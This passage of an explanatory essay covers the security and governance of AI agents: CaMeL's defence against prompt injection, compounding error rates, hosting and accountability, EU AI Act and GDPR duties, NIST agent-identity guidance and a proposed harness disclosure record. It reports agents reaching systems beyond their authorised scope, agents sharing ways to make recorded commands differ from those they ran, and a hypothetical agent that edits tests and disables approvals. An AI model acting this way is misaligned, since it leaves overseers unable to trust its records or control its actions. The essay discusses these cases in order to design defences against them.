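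CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a fixed check more information by tracking where data came from. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, records the source of each piece of data, and checks a policy before every tool call.

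Suppose a user asks the agent to send the meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email. The first model might write:

email = latest_email(sender = "Bob")

address = extract_address(email)

send_file("notes.pdf", to = address)

The second model handles only the middle line. A hidden instruction in the email to send the company's passwords as well has no effect, because the program has no step for sending passwords and the email can't add one. The email could still supply an attacker's address for the notes, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted email, so a policy can block the message or require the user's approval.

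*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents under attack while they carry out ordinary tasks, and completed a comparable share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest and finds CaMeL substantially more secure than filtering the available tools or adding warnings to the prompt.

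CaMeL's design suggests that it would do worse on tasks where the agent has to follow instructions it finds in data. For example, a user may want an agent to open a shared to-do list and do the tasks on it. CaMeL treats the list as data, so the list can't determine the agent's next steps. The user would have to approve those steps or treat the list as a trusted source, which would also let anyone who can edit the list direct the agent.

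*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the method to groups of agents, where one agent may pass injected text to another. It applies the same separation inside each agent, so that text arriving through a tool can't change what the agent does next. It also predicts that CaMeL will reduce task completion less as models get better at writing programs and planning. If so, better models would make this outside check more practical, whereas they had the opposite effect on the context resets that Anthropic removed.

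CaMeL protects less against overeager agents. If a user asks for a cleanup of old branches and the first model writes a program that deletes a colleague's branches, the mistake is already in the trusted program. No untrusted text is involved, so tracking where data came from doesn't help. A policy could still protect them, but only if someone had written one. Auto mode's classifier is tuned mainly to catch this kind of mistake.

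### How small error rates add up

The earlier figure of 63%, for a thousand attempts that each had a one in a thousand chance of working, is one case of a general formula. If each of n independent actions has a probability p of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of a violation per action | After 1,000 actions | After 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (p = 0.001) | 63% | Nearly 100% |
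| 1 in 100,000 (p = 0.00001) | 1% | 63% |

A model that is 100 times more reliable can take 100 times as many actions at the same total risk. This greatly benefits a developer who runs a few hundred commands a week. A company whose agents take millions of actions could use up the benefit quickly, especially if it runs more agents because the model is better.

With a separate approver, p is the chance that the agent attempts a violation multiplied by the chance that the approver misses it. If one in every 10,000 of an agent's actions is a harmful attempt, it will make about ten such attempts in 100,000 actions. An approver that misses 17% would let through about 1.7 of them, while reviewers as inattentive as the paid testers would let through about 8.6. This comparison is only illustrative because the rates come from different sets of commands, but it suggests that replacing a tired reviewer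 with a model can be a real improvement, even if the remaining risk is too high for some uses.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every action and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In practice, failures tend to cluster. In Leong's test with the explicit prohibition, false orders worked on GPT-4.1-mini 24.0% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely with the wording. Of the 50 orders, 29 never worked and 12 worked at least half the time. If nobody is choosing the wording, clustering makes a run with no violations more likely than the formula predicts for the same average rate, but a run with one violation may contain several.

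An attacker who tries all 50 false orders can find the ones that work and keep using them, so the average no longer describes the risk. The same wording may also work against every customer whose agent uses that model. If the attacker finds text that misleads both the agent and its approver, multiplying their error rates doesn't give the chance that both fail. Anthropic reduces this danger by not showing tool results to its classifier.

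A correct fixed rule holds however often an attacker tries to get past it, so it is most valuable for actions that people can define precisely and that must never happen, such as deleting the only backup or paying an unapproved supplier. A model's judgement is more useful when the right answer depends on what the user meant, but someone then has to decide what error rate is tolerable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

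### What the 2026 incidents add

In several tests during 2026, agents reached systems outside their authorised scope, in some cases through misconfigured environments. The incidents show that the models' own restraint could not be relied on to keep agents within scope, even when the companies that built the models were running them. They also show that an outside boundary can be faulty.

They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Estimating a rate would require counting the comparable runs in which the agents stayed within scope. Tests can also differ from ordinary use, because developers may disable safeguards or give agents tasks that involve breaking into systems.

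The incidents also do not show that a correctly configured boundary would have failed. In a misconfigured test, an agent may have had good reason to think that a real system was part of the exercise. More careful judgement might have led the agent to stop and ask, but the agent could not have known the authorised scope unless someone had described it correctly.

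## Who runs the host program and who answers for it

The person who describes an agent's authorised scope may work for the company that trained the model, the company that uses the agent, or neither. A permission check that runs entirely outside the model still belongs to the company that made the model if that company also runs the host program. Choosing whether the model or the host program should have control is therefore different from choosing between the *model provider*, which trains a model and sells access to it, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the agent.

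### Three ways to run an agent

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how the company's products have changed. In 2023 Anthropic sold only access to the model. Developers sent a prompt, received a reply and built everything else. In 2025 it released Claude Code, a finished host program that people could run on their own computers, and later a kit for building other agents from the same code. With Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the host itself, and the customer supplies the task, tools and limits.

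| | Deployer runs the host | User runs it locally | Model provider runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | On the deployer's servers or rented storage | In files on the user's computer | On the provider's servers |
| Credentials | In the deployer's own store | Often the user's own account and keys | In the provider's vault |
| Who can stop the agent | Deployer | User, or an employer that controls the account | Customer, through the service, or the provider |
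| Changing to another company's model | Records stay; the deployer adapts and retests the host | Files stay; the product may not accept the new model | Customer exports what it can and sets up another host |

The model provider can stop an agent by refusing to answer its calls, no matter who runs the host, unless the deployer has its own copy of the model. The provider also receives the text sent to the model in each call, so running the host doesn't keep any records in that text private from the provider.

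The local arrangement gives the user the most direct control but can leave an employer with very little. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against running agents under a person's own account. The agent can then do everything the user can, and other systems record its actions as the user's. If the agent pushes a bad change to the shared repository, the log will show the developer's name, even if the developer didn't know about the push. The employer may also have no central list of the agents its staff are running.

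Some customers run the sandbox on their own infrastructure while Anthropic runs the agent loop. The agent's files and network connections then stay with the customer, but anything the model reads still has to reach Anthropic, which also keeps the session log.

### The case for hosting, and the dependence it creates

Anthropic argues that most companies gain nothing by maintaining a host program, because it doesn't distinguish their product from a competitor's. They would have to store the history, isolate the code, protect credentials, work out what happened when an agent did something surprising, and find somewhere to run long tasks. They would also have to revise the host whenever the model changed, as Anthropic did when it dropped its context resets. Compaction and tool execution differ between companies' models, so a provider can tune its host to its own models more closely than a customer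 who wants to support several providers can.

Anthropic's evidence comes from its own customers. One engineer at Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, took weeks instead of months to build an agent that writes and submits fixes. Anthropic is selling the service, and nobody compared it with a competent alternative. But NIST gives independent reason to think many customers would do worse on their own. It finds that people give agents their personal passwords and leave long-lived keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. For a small company, a professionally run vault could be a large improvement.

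The same features make a company dependent on its supplier. After a year on a hosted service, its session logs are on the supplier's servers, its permission rules are in the supplier's format and its prompts are tuned to the supplier's host program. To change models, the company would have to issue new credentials and retest the agent's work. It can make switching easier by keeping its own copy of the original records and storing its project instructions as plain text.

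Hosting also affects who holds the evidence when something goes wrong. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, points out that the vendor keeps the record of a hosted agent's steps, while the customer keeps the logs of the systems the agent acted on. In the failing-test example, the repository's log would show the push, but only the vendor's log would show what the agent had read beforehand.

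Customers may need both logs long after an event. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened.

A better model might need fewer instructions and make fewer mistakes, but the supplier would still hold the history and could still change the host program.

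### How the EU AI Act separates models from systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, also distinguishes the model from the system built around it. It has one set of duties for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and form part of many products, and another for *AI systems*. According to one of its recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Under the Act, then, a language agent is a system that includes its host program.

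Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. These duties have applied since August 2025. They do not require providers to give the user of a particular agent a log of its actions or a way to stop it.

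Those requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, and most of them fall on the system's provider. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A company that builds a recruiting agent for its own staff around another company's model is both the agent's provider and its deployer.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

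### Logs, human oversight and the deployer's duties

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. A model that stores nothing between calls cannot keep these logs on its own, and a note it chooses to write is not an automatic record.

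*Article 14* requires that the system be designed so people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure.

A better model can help by explaining its work clearly, but stopping an agent involves more than stopping the model. If a command is already running in the sandbox, the host has to end it, cancel any retries and leave the files in a known condition. Reversing a change requires an earlier version to restore.

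Article 14 also calls for awareness of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. So an approval box may not be enough if people approve nearly everything, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

*Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. It must keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have covered both delays that TechRadar reports.

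Article 19 gives the system's provider the same six-month duty to keep logs, but only those "under its control." If a company builds a recruiting agent on a general hosting service, the company may be the system's provider while the hosting service holds the logs. The company would then need a contract that guarantees access to them.

All three articles require functions outside the model's weights, most clearly storage and a way to interrupt the system. They give much less support to the claim that the host must direct the work. The model in a high-risk agent could choose every step, as long as the system recorded events and people could intervene. The articles also do not require a reference monitor, although one might help a provider comply.

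### When an agent falls under these duties

Under the Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how capable its model is or how long it runs unattended. An agent that repairs software tests would ordinarily not be high-risk. If a manager used the same agent to rate developers' performance from their commits, it probably would be, because the Act lists systems that evaluate workers. Other listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on admission to education and managing critical infrastructure.

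The manager's company could then have more than a deployer's duties, because under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk replaces the original supplier as its provider. The original supplier normally has to cooperate and hand over information, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In that case, the company could have to account for a host program that it didn't write and cannot inspect.

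An exception covers systems in a listed area that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that converts job applications to a common format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. The exception never applies to systems that profile people. Someone who uses an agent purely for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act. Even when an agent isn't high-risk, other duties can apply, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

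These articles don't determine who pays for a damaged repository. That depends on the parties' contracts and on liability law.

### Erasing what an agent remembers

Data protection law applies to far more agents, because it doesn't depend on the high-risk category. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when the data are no longer necessary, or when the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains.

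The duty falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A deployer is usually the controller of its agent's memories, and a hosting service acts on the deployer's instructions. A hosting service that used the agent's sessions to train models for its own purposes would be a controller for that use.

A note that a named developer likes to skip tests is personal data, and so is a remark about a colleague who has never used the agent. The colleague has the same right as the developer. The company can delete both records from the host program's store if it finds every copy.

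The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that the law requires the controller to keep. If a high-risk agent's logs must be kept for six months, its deployer might have to delete a memory now but keep the log entry it came from. The AI Act doesn't require the deployer of an ordinary coding agent to keep that log.

The law is less certain for trained-in memory because it may be unclear whether the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities must assess case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If the training was unlawful, they may order a company to erase the training data or even the model.

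An adapter trained on one employee's sessions seems easier to link to that employee than a large model trained on millions of documents, but it is also easier to delete. Deletion would be hardest with a single set of weights continually trained on many customers' data, because removing one person's data could mean retraining on everyone else's. This is a practical reason to keep personal facts in a store, even if a model becomes very good at remembering them.

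### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, NIST is preparing voluntary guidance on how to identify agents and limit what they may do. In January 2026 it published a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. In February it announced the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which combines support for industry standards, work on open protocols and research into agent identity.

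NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) works with companies on practical security problems. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and which existing standards might need adapting. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on the project.

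NIST drew on these comments for its August post, which recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The repository's log could then record that an agent pushed the change on a particular developer's behalf. NIST also recommends narrow permissions that expire quickly. A newer method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the sender of an access token to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

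In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026) that sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. The post says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST therefore favours authorisation from outside the model, but leaves the model free to choose its steps. NIST acknowledges that today's technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

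In mid-November 2026, the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments", with the scope still open. (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, following an executive order.) Biometric Update expects the project to produce a practice guide with example implementations built from commercial products.

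*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued by NIST with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as at least one model plus the software that gives it tools. Its ten voluntary practices include keeping evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The document does not count actions directed by an attacker as control incidents, which rules out successful prompt injections. This exclusion matters most to companies that use agents on untrusted material, and TechRadar objects to it.

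### A common record of the host program

Before judging whether a host program worked, an auditor needs to know which one was running. In October, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposed a common format for recording this. It divides the host into eight components, shown here with questions an auditor might ask after an agent pushed a bad change.

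| Component | What it controls | Question after a bad push |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides a task, orders its steps and stops | Could it finish without a passing test? |
| Context and memory | What the model receives and what lasts between sessions | Which memory files did the host load? |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions are available and how output becomes action | Which tools could push code? |
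| Operational knowledge | Lasting instructions and procedures | Did the instructions say to run the tests? |
| Sandboxing | Limits on files, networks and processes | Could a command reach the repository directly? |
| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden | Did a push need approval at the time? |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the work and records of it | Had anyone changed the tests? |
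| Execution runtime and lifecycle | Checkpoints, retries and time limits | Could a retry have sent the push twice? |

The list includes only components that recur across systems, correspond to a separate mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly change the agent's capability, safety, auditability or cost.

Sandboxing and permissions have separate entries because either can fail without the other. When an agent deletes the wrong folder inside an intact sandbox, the permissions are at fault. If a process escapes the sandbox, even a cautious approval rule can't contain it. An auditor couldn't tell which protection was missing if the supplier disclosed only a "security layer".

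Gertler and colleagues record the model's version alongside the host because developers train models with particular hosts, so the boundary between the two isn't always sharp. Changing either can change the results. They cite a test of phone-app development in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed one of 50 tasks (2%) in one host and six (12%) in another. With so few completed tasks, the test is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

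They also cite a safety result from OpenAI. In preliminary tests, its models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their scope could fall more than a hundredfold when the product's host and system prompt replaced the research set-up. OpenAI reported this itself, for one evaluation, and the comparison doesn't separate the host's effect from the prompt's. Even so, a safety score published without the host's configuration could badly mislead a customer.

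### What disclosure would let an auditor check

A description written at release goes out of date if someone changes the host later. Gertler and colleagues therefore want five records: what shipped, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, every material change during it, and the configuration and outcome at the end. The record of each change would give the old and new values, who or what requested it, who authorised it and how long it lasted.

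Suppose an agent edits a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval that the tool required. Each change might look minor on its own, and a release document would show none of them. With the proposed records, an auditor could put the changes in order, compare them with the list of parts that were allowed to change, and tell whether a person or the agent had turned off the approval.

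Gertler and colleagues used Claude Code's documentation to fill in an example entry, and found that existing logs, file comparisons and permission events would allow a partial reconstruction of a run. But Claude Code doesn't itself produce the records they want of a run's start, changes and end.

Records aren't guaranteed to be true. An agent that can disable an approval might also leave that change out of the record. During OpenAI's July incident, agents shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The host therefore has to store the records where the agent can't alter them, and an auditor has to compare them with independent evidence, such as the repository's log.

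The proposed format also leaves out much of what an investigation would need. It doesn't cover every tool call, so the auditor would still need the session log to find out what the agent did. A record could show that a push required approval, but not whether the approver had read the change. A public record might contain only a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that a file was the original, but only if the supplier had kept the file and would hand it over.

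Suppliers may resist disclosing the details of a host because these can be trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues find documentation duties in the AI Act and in laws in Colorado, California and South Korea, but no law that requires a common record of the host. They expect more from benchmark leaderboards and large customers, which could require such a record as a condition of listing or purchase. Their eight components come mainly from studies of coding agents, and nobody has yet shown that they suit agents in other fields.

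With a hosted agent, the company being investigated may have trained the model, written the host program and kept the log. A customer who wants an independent audit would have to secure access to the log in the contract, before anything goes wrong.
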